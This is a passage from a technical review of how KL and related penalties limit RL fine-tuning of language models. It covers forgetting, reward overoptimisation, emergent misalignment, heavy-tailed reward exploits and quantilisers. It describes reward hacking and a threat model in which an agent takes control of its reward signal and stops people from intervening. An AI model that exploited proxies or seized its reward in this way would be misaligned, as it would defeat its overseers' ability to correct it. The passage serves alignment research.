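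Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each one to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Forgetting was the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. For the two larger models, in percentage points:

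| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: forgetting | RL: gain | RL: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

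Supervised training on Countdown also damaged ordinary conversation. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat test from 41.6% to zero, whereas the win rate after RL was 42.0%.

These RL runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference to either gains or forgetting, except when the Llama models trained on instructions. Most of the protection against forgetting therefore came from on-policy training, and a developer who removes the penalty may still keep that protection.

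To explain this, Chen and colleagues simulated a policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one closer to the new task. On-policy training moved the second curve towards the new task and left the first largely in place. Training on outside data also took probability away from the first curve. But when the policy had only one curve, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than training on outside data. It also began to cause forgetting in the two-curve version when the new task was far away. On-policy training thus protects old behaviour best when the base model already does something close to what the new task requires.

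### Limits of the forgetting law

In a comparison close to the oracle experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models with supervised learning on up to five correct responses per prompt from the initial model. These responses are samples from the base policy conditioned on success, the same distribution as the oracle labels. Yet the models forgot a great deal. Llama-3.2-1B, trained this way on general knowledge, ended with a forward KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With RL, it ended with a forward KL of 4.1 and lost 0.3 points.

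The trained model did not stay close to the base model, even though its training data came from a distribution that was close. Repeated passes over a few fixed responses may have taught the model those responses instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new responses at the start of each pass removed most or all of the forgetting in the Qwen models, and target accuracy was similar to or higher than with ordinary supervised training.

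Chen and colleagues also found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. Training Llama-3.2-1B on another model's answers to the knowledge questions moved it further from its starting point, to a forward KL of 48.4, but it lost fewer points, 28.9. A correlation measures only straight-line relationships, and Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, so the 0.52 is not directly comparable with the R² of 0.71.

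Differences between tasks were even larger. After RL on Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a forward KL of 34.9 and had lost 0.9 points. After supervised training on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, it had a KL of only 3.0 but had lost 14 points. A KL limit that prevents forgetting on one task may therefore not prevent it on another.

### Length as a cheap improvement

A model can keep its old abilities and still fail to learn the intended new behaviour. In the summarisation experiments described earlier, Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its DPO reward better in smaller models and in models trained with smaller KL budgets. They suggest that limited capacity, whether from the model's size or its KL budget, makes a model rely more on simple features.

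A small budget can have this effect even if capacity is unlimited. Suppose half of the base model's answers are long and 1% are unusually careful, independently of each other. The proxy adds 1 for length and 3 for care. The exponential tilt then gives:

| β | KL (nats) | Long answers | Careful answers | Share of proxy gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.008 | 55% | 1.8% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 62% | 4.3% | 55% |
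| 1 | 0.44 | 73% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 88% | 80% | 14% |

For a small change, the probability of a feature moves in proportion to its reward times p(1 − p), where p is its base probability. The p(1 − p) factor is 25 times larger for length than for care, because half of the base model's answers are already long and few are careful. If people don't value length, two-thirds of the proxy gain is worthless at the tightest limit in the table, but only 14% at the loosest. Loosening the limit makes more of the gain useful here because careful answers deserve their high proxy scores. It would make things worse if the rare, high-scoring answers were exploits.

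Rafailov and colleagues penalised length directly in experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the model still overoptimised, perhaps even more than without the penalty.

### Broad and narrow misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, note that experts surveyed before the original discovery was published found it highly unexpected. The training examples fit at least two policies, one that misbehaves only in the narrow area and one that misbehaves in general.

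The general policy may be closer to the base model in weight space. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) summarises work by Soligo, Turner and others as finding that broad misalignment needs a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. If so, a limit on weight movement could favour broad misalignment, the more harmful of the two. In the subliminal-learning experiments, a penalty on weight distance similarly strengthened a hidden bias.

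It remains uncertain how stable the broad solution is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. When lengths were equalised, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

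### A KL penalty as a defence

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents broad misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, adding the penalty to the supervised loss. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to the training data, as well as held-out questions from the same area. A language model judged the answers. Learning the narrow behaviour counted in a method's favour, because it showed that the method still let a customer teach the model something specific. The results for medical advice were:

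| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

(These coefficients multiply a penalty on a supervised loss, so they are not comparable with the values of β used in RL.)

A penalty coefficient of 0.03 roughly halved broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact. At 0.1, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by at least 90% on all four datasets, but it removed 31% to 62% of the narrow behaviour. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on medical data showed a similar pattern, with the penalty reducing misaligned answers to general questions from 35% to 2.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

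The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. In one test, the model had to do arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, such as + for × and × for +. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty never improved on the base model's 0% or 1%. In an RL run on school mathematics, accuracy was 91% without a penalty, 88% with a coefficient of 0.1 and 61% with a coefficient of 1, below the 66% the model scored before training.

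The penalty did not always hurt performance on unfamiliar material. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training. Perhaps learning a little-known language conflicts less with the base model's existing behaviour than giving a familiar symbol a new meaning does.

The protection may also be temporary. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the later work by Soligo and others found that a small amount of further training without the penalty made the misalignment general.

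Mixing ordinary, harmless examples into the training data worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which already misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did, and excluded refusals. Adding 5% of this data reduced broad misalignment by an average of 94% in the 7-billion-parameter model and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. They calculated the KL penalty only on the fine-tuning data, whereas these examples train the model on how to behave outside the narrow area.

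### Closest in behaviour and closest in weights

Whether the narrow or the broad policy is closer depends on what we measure and on which prompts. Suppose one weight, w₁, affects all of a model's answers and another, w₂, affects only its medical answers. The log-odds of a harmful answer are −6 + 2w₁ + w₂ on medical prompts and −6 + 2w₁ on general prompts. Both weights start at zero, so the base model gives a harmful answer 0.25% of the time. Training on bad medical advice then raises the rate on medical prompts to 50%, which it can do in several ways:

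| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Weight distance | KL, medical prompts | KL, general prompts | Harmful answers, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the medical weight moves | 0 | 6 | 6.00 | 2.31 | 0 | 0.25% |
| Only the shared weight moves | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 50% |
| Both move equally | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.31 | 0.35 | 12% |
| Smallest weight change | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.68 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 23% |

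A limit on weight distance favours the last solution, which makes almost a quarter of general answers harmful. Plain gradient descent finds the same solution without any penalty, because the loss is twice as steep in w₁ as in w₂. Adam would move both weights about equally. KL on medical prompts is the same for all four solutions, but a KL average that includes general prompts favours the narrow one.

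A small change to shared weights can alter the model's answers to many kinds of prompt, as may happen in emergent misalignment. The weight distance is then small, but the KL divergence across those prompts can be large.

This simple model does not explain all of Kaczér and colleagues' results. Their penalty applied only to the fine-tuning data, so if the two weights moved in fixed proportion, it should have reduced the narrow and broad changes by the same share. In the medical runs, a coefficient of 0.1 removed about 48% of the increase in log-odds on general questions but only 11% on medical ones. The experiments do not show why. Penalising changes in the model's internal activations, another way to keep it close to the original, had almost no effect on misalignment at any strength they tried.

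## Can the proxy be exploited inside a small KL budget?

A small KL budget can allow severe exploitation if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so making an extremely rare response a little less rare adds almost nothing to it. If that response has a high enough proxy score, the average proxy reward can rise steeply while the policy hardly changes.

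### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the intended reward plus an error and ask how the error is distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than under any exponential distribution, meaning that this probability multiplied by e^(ct) grows without limit for every positive c. A distribution with a tail probability of 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

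Suppose the probability that a base-model response scores above t on the proxy is 1/t². Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. If fine-tuning raises that frequency to once in 1,000 and otherwise keeps responses in their old proportions, the average score rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence is 0.001 × ln(100,000) − 0.001, or about 0.0105 nats. Higher thresholds are cheaper still:

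| Threshold t | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | at least 10 | 0.0105 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | at least 10 | 0.00015 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | at least 10 | 0.000002 |

Raising the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t from p to q adds about qt to the average reward and requires at most q ln(1/p) nats of KL. The KL per unit of added reward is at most ln(1/p)/t. With a tail of 1/t², this is 2 ln(t)/t, which approaches zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), it stays at 1, so a gain of 10 requires nearly 10 nats however high the threshold is.

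Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any average proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget reaches that reward. A KL penalty doesn't help either, because the penalised objective then has no maximum at any β. But the intended reward barely changes if its own tails are light. If it is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the square-root bound limits the change to 0.145 in the first row of the table and 0.002 in the last. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which is a little misleading because the average response is about as good as before. The developer loses the improvement that the proxy score seems to show.

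### When loosening the limit keeps helping

When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the result is the opposite. Average quality grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls, provided the base policy's responses have no maximum quality. The exponential tilt multiplies each base probability by exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, which is therefore the same as under a perfect proxy with the same β.

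Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light tails, but it fails when the error has an exponential tail, because the penalised objective then has no maximum once β is small enough. The argument works for thinner tails, such as Gaussian ones.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses within one standard deviation of average, where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the noisy, middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores never gets average quality beyond a limit of about one standard deviation. (The paper, which gives this example in a footnote, puts the limit at zero, but it works out at one.)

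Dependence between a reward model's error and true quality may also explain why the gold score peaked and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since light-tailed, independent errors would not have made it fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that whatever raises the error in a small reward model also tends to lower quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

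### Tests of two reward models

Two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

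Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the team also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. Selecting Llama's higher-scoring responses would gain far more at the same KL divergence.

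These tests are reassuring about ordinary scores but much less so about very rare ones. A sample of 30,000 responses gives almost no information about scores that occur once in 100 million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Both models are also small by current standards.

A reward model with a limited input length can give only finitely many scores, so its tail is never strictly heavy. The danger is a tail that looks heavy over the range training can reach. A developer can remove this danger by capping the reward. With a cap of 10, the response that scored above 10,000 would add at most 0.01 to the average if it appeared once in 1,000 responses. But a cap can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

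### Would training find these policies?

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but on-policy training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. In a run of 2 million responses, the length Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, a one-in-100-million response has about a 2% chance of appearing. However, the run would probably include at least one response scoring above 1,000, since under the 1/t² tail these occur about once in a million attempts. Making such responses 1% of the output adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Training could therefore make the proxy much less useful without finding the most extreme exploits.

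Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, KL and proxy reward would more likely both grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a cap on KL. A policy at the cap can still raise its proxy reward by finding more extreme exploits, but it has to reduce KL elsewhere, either by exploiting less often or by giving up real improvements. If exploits contribute 10 points of average reward and better writing contributes 1, exploiting half as often loses 5 points and giving up the better writing loses only 1, so the policy gives up the better writing first. The argument is informal, and they did not test it in a training run.

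### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a property developers can estimate, the correlation r between the proxy and the intended reward on the base policy's behaviour. For example, if a learned reward's mean squared error is 20% of the intended reward's variance, r is at least 0.8. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with less intended reward than the base policy.

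Take a single prompt and rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled intended reward V. We can then write

P = rV + E,

where E is uncorrelated with V under the base policy and has variance 1 − r². When the policy changes from π₀ to π, the average of E changes by

Σ [π(y) − π₀(y)] E(y) = Σ [√π₀(y) E(y)] × [(π(y) − π₀(y)) / √π₀(y)].

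By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², where

χ² = Σ [π(y) − π₀(y)]² / π₀(y)

is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀. The rest of the proxy's gain must come from V, so

gain in V ≥ [gain in P − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r.

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the intended reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. A developer can therefore confirm an improvement without measuring the intended reward on the new policy.

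The guarantee is demanding, though. The same inequality limits the proxy's own gain to √χ², so the bound is positive only for a policy that achieves a large share of that maximum:

| Correlation r | Share of the maximum proxy gain needed | Best guaranteed gain in V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.63 √χ² |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.50 √χ² |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.27 √χ² |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.15 √χ² |

Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound. In those cases, a developer who maximised the bound would keep the base policy, which would avoid reward hacking but miss the improvement.

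### Why chi-squared divergence is stricter about rare responses

KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the fine-tuned policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π₀ over the same responses, minus 1. A response that has become twice as likely contributes 0.69 to the KL average and 2 to the chi-squared average, while one that has become a million times as likely contributes 13.8 to the KL average and 1,000,000 to the chi-squared average.

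This closes the loophole in the heavy-tailed example. Raising a probability from p to q, with everything else in proportion, gives a chi-squared divergence of (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. That is about 100 in every row of the earlier table, even as the KL divergence falls to two millionths of a nat. More generally, raising the average of a proxy with standard deviation σ by an amount g requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (g/σ)². As long as the proxy's variance is finite, no policy can therefore have an unlimited proxy gain and a vanishing chi-squared divergence. (A tail of 1/t² has infinite variance, so it falls just outside this result, but a tail of 1/t³ is also heavy and falls within it.)

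### Distance over actions and over visited states

When a policy acts many times in a row, small changes to its actions can add up. For example, if a base policy moves one step left or right with equal probability and a fine-tuned version moves right 55% of the time, the KL divergence between them is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps the fine-tuned policy is on average 100 places to the right of where it started, more than three standard deviations from the base policy's average position, and the KL divergence between the two distributions of positions is about 5 nats.

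Laidlaw and colleagues found this kind of drift in a simulation of diabetes treatment. One policy's actions were close to the base policy's, usually giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compared policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state (or takes each action in each state), with later visits counting for less. They also proved that for any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions, however it is scaled, there is some environment where a policy improves the penalised proxy reward but does worse than the base policy on the intended reward.

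The two kinds of distance are the same for a chatbot's reply to a single prompt, because the model doesn't influence which prompt it receives. They differ when a model uses tools or talks to someone over many turns, because its earlier actions affect its later inputs.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings:

- **Traffic:** self-driving cars join a motorway among human drivers. The intended reward is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which a car can raise by stopping on the slip road so that motorway traffic never has to let anyone in.
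- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **Chat:** a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trains against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter one playing the intended reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid world, but standing in the sprinkler makes every plant look watered.

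The table gives the median intended reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. For distance over states, the table shows the better of two versions, one of which also counts actions.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | States, KL | States, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
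| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Switching the penalty from actions to states generally made more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared. With penalties on actions, the glucose policies were no better than the base policy. With penalties on states, they achieved up to 86% of the improvement from training directly on the intended reward. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement from direct training. A practical drawback is that the method needs a second network, trained to tell the two policies' states apart, to estimate the divergence.

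Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength by the intended reward it produced. A developer usually can't see that reward, so it also matters how precisely the strength must be set. In the chat experiment, policies trained with chi-squared penalties beat the base policy at five of the nine strengths tested, spanning a factor of 100, while those trained with KL penalties did so at only two. One of the five runs at the best KL strength still ended in reward hacking, winning 12% of comparisons with the base model.

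However, that experiment does not cleanly compare the two divergences. Its KL penalty used the K3 estimator in the loss, where the estimator has the gradient of forward KL, and its chi-squared penalty included the same forward KL term. The result is better evidence for adding a chi-squared term to forward KL than for replacing the usual reverse KL.

### Limiting the probability ratio

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to preference training by changing one line of DPO. Let z be the ratio π/π₀ for a response. DPO uses β ln z as the response's implicit reward, and the paper's method, chi-squared preference optimisation, uses β(z + ln z). This amounts to penalising both KL and chi-squared divergence.

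If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty multiplies any response's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is roughly exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are 21 and 485 million.

A small example from the paper shows what this protects against. Half of the base model's answers are ordinary and worth 0.5. Two rare answers each appear once in 2,000 attempts, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and all remaining answers are worthless. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare answer, and the reward model may then mistake the worthless one for the best. The resulting policies are:

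| β | KL: ordinary answer | KL: worthless rare answer | Combined: ordinary answer | Combined: worthless rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 1.1% | 79% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |

The KL policy works here if β is well chosen, but the combined penalty works over a much wider range of β. The combined penalty does worse when the reward model's guess is correct. At β = 0.05, the KL policy would then give the best answer 96% of the time, compared with only 0.5% under the combined penalty.

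Huang and colleagues proved that the amount of preference data their method needs to match a given policy grows with 1 + χ² for that policy alone, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen. But if a policy always gives an answer that the base model gives one time in a million, 1 + χ² is a million, so their guarantee is useful mainly for policies close to the base model.

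Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, directly cap the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues list them among the alternatives to regularisation. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's responses by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction. If it draws from the top 1%, no response becomes more than 100 times as likely, and no other policy with that cap earns more proxy reward. Best-of-n similarly makes no response more than n times as likely.

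For a Gaussian proxy, drawing from the top 1% gains 2.67 standard deviations, compared with a maximum of 3.03 for any policy at the same KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The cost is much greater for rare behaviours. The next table gives the highest probability a behaviour can reach under three limits, each just loose enough to allow the top-1% policy:

| Base probability | KL of 4.6 nats | χ² of 99 | Ratio of 100 |
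|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 57% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 38% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 28% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The stricter limits restrict rare correct proofs as much as rare exploits. A developer who uses these limits gives up most of the possible improvement if they expect the best solutions to be very rare under the base model, but little if they mainly want better versions of common answers.

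A ratio cap limits harm without any assumption about the proxy. If a response's harm is never negative, drawing from the top 1% of responses by proxy score can raise the average harm to at most 100 times the base policy's level. That is a strong guarantee if the base model causes serious harm once in a billion responses, and a weak one if it does so once in a thousand.

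## What if the base model is a poor standard of good behaviour?

Limits on KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and probability ratios all restrict change from the base model, so they give little protection against anything the base model already does wrong. Developers would rather limit change from the behaviour of people they trust, but the base model is a network trained to predict what people write, and fine-tuning can amplify small errors in those predictions.

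### Imitators and the people they imitate

A policy can be close to an imitator of trusted people without being close to the people themselves. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a coin. Suppose the trusted coin always lands tails, and an imitator that has seen only some of its tosses gives heads a probability of 1 in 1,000. The trusted coin's KL divergence from the imitator, which is the direction imitation training minimises, is 0.001 nats. A fine-tuned policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the policy's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does.

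Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions that are both near a third can be far from each other. If the proxy rewards heads, a KL budget of 1 nat from the imitator allows the fine-tuned model to produce heads 22% of the time.

### Why simple behaviour requires little divergence

The coin example shows that an imitator's errors can matter, but not which errors to expect. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could be predicting the trusted people's actions. It gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2^−n, then raises the weights of programs that predict well. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly. A behaviour's description length is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple behaviours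 start with more weight.

For any program in the mixture and some event E that has never happened, we can write a twin program that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards acts to obtain nearly the maximum reward. The twin needs extra code to detect E, define the reward, set a target and search for a policy that reaches it. If this code takes Δ extra bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

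Past data cannot change that ratio, because the twins differ only after E. Every program in the mixture has such a twin, so when E first happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least that share of its probability. By the ln(1/p) rule, a policy that always seeks reward from then on has a divergence of at most

KL ≤ Δ ln 2 nats.

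The published statement divides by log 2, which gives a looser bound, but the proof supports the tighter one used here. If Δ were 20 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 13.9 nats, about what it takes to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. If Δ were a more realistic 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, it would be at most 693 nats. The bound holds even if the trusted people would never behave that way.

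Before E, the policy can imitate the base model without using any of its budget. If it does, tests that don't include E would show nothing unusual.

More imitation data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, and this happens extremely slowly. For example, an agent's trillionth action is unprecedented when it happens, but "the trillionth action" is a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The budget that keeps the agent safe can grow only at about that rate.

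Cohen and colleagues assume, separately from the theorem, that near-maximal reward is harmful. They support this premise with the case of an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from intervening. The size of Δ is also uncertain. One part of it is the length of a number that combines the reward target with the probability of the agent's whole history. Choosing the target carefully may keep that number simple, but the paper gives no estimate.

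### The silent teacher

To test whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student, both played by the base model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained only the teacher's side. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

The team first tried a constant penalty per token but could not find a strength that worked. The penalty either stopped the teacher from learning or became negligible once the teacher had found a high-scoring strategy. They then built a hard cap into the policy, so that its total divergence from Mixtral over an episode could not exceed 10 or 20 nats. Training adjusted only a single added layer, which modified Mixtral's next-token probabilities.

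With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, worth 0.5. Silence also takes few tokens, so more replies fit into each episode, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably, but it still used most of its budget trying to be.

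Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself is likely to produce more, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. When the team doubled the length of the episodes without raising the total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the average divergence per token halved. The average divergence per token can therefore be low even when the model's behaviour has changed completely.

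GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of transcript pairs and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a real teacher would stay silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. If they are right, the trained policy was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. But nobody counted such transcripts in Mixtral's training data, and web text contains plenty of blank templates and badly formatted dialogue. The low KL divergence of silence could therefore reflect accurate prediction of messy text or a bias towards simple patterns. Comparing simple and complicated behaviours that are equally rare in the training data would help separate these explanations.

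The experiment also does not test the theorem's most worrying step. Silence is simple, but not because it results from a general search for high reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment does show that RL can find a simple, unhelpful pattern in an imitator and make it permanent with a modest budget.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to some other measures. Under a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes), only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL budget at least prevents the fine-tuned policy from taking actions to which the base policy gives zero probability. Their remedy is a base policy that gives zero probability to more actions.

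An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models. The proposed one keeps only the most plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose four equally plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2%, 1% and 0%. The ordinary imitator gives it the average, 2%, so a KL budget of about 3.9 nats could make the action certain, whereas the proposed imitator gives it zero, so no finite budget allows it.

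When the models disagree, the minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model of the trusted people is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. A policy within K nats of the imitator is then also within K nats of the trusted people, a guarantee the coin example lacked.

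To be confident of keeping the true model, the imitator has to keep models with very small weights. The more models it keeps, the more their predictions will differ and the more often it will ask for help. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that the cubes of the help-request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. Requests must therefore become rare, but their total can grow without limit. For example, if the probability fell as the number of steps to the power of −0.4, it would be 0.4% after a million steps, and the imitator would have asked for help about 6,600 times.

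Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every possibility that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent an AI system from using better methods that no person would think of.

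In a LessWrong discussion named after the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter's main objection is that the plan works only until someone wants a system to do what people cannot. Another replies that if past rewards extend to a new situation, past standards of normal behaviour probably do too. A third doubts this, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if it involves steps they would never have taken. The objection is strong for research but weaker for routine work, where there is less to gain from departing from ordinary human methods.

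### How far the argument applies to current training

Language models are not Solomonoff imitators. They are trained on a prediction loss that a Bayesian would also choose, and some researchers believe that neural networks favour short programs, but this does not show that a network assigns probability to a twin that seeks maximum reward after some new event. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent such a twin. Even if it can, training would still have to find that policy, and the theorem shows only that it exists.

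The theorem's budget covers divergence over an agent's entire life, treated as one unbroken history, while most training code measures divergence per response or per token and starts again with each prompt. An average of 0.01 nats per token over a million tokens adds up to 10,000 nats, far more than the 693 in the example above.

Many recent runs have even looser limits. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and that DAPO has no KL term. If that coefficient applied to a whole response, the penalty for a divergence of 693 nats would be 0.69, less than a typical reward of 1 for a correct answer. The theorem describes a weakness of tight limits, and these runs do not have tight limits.

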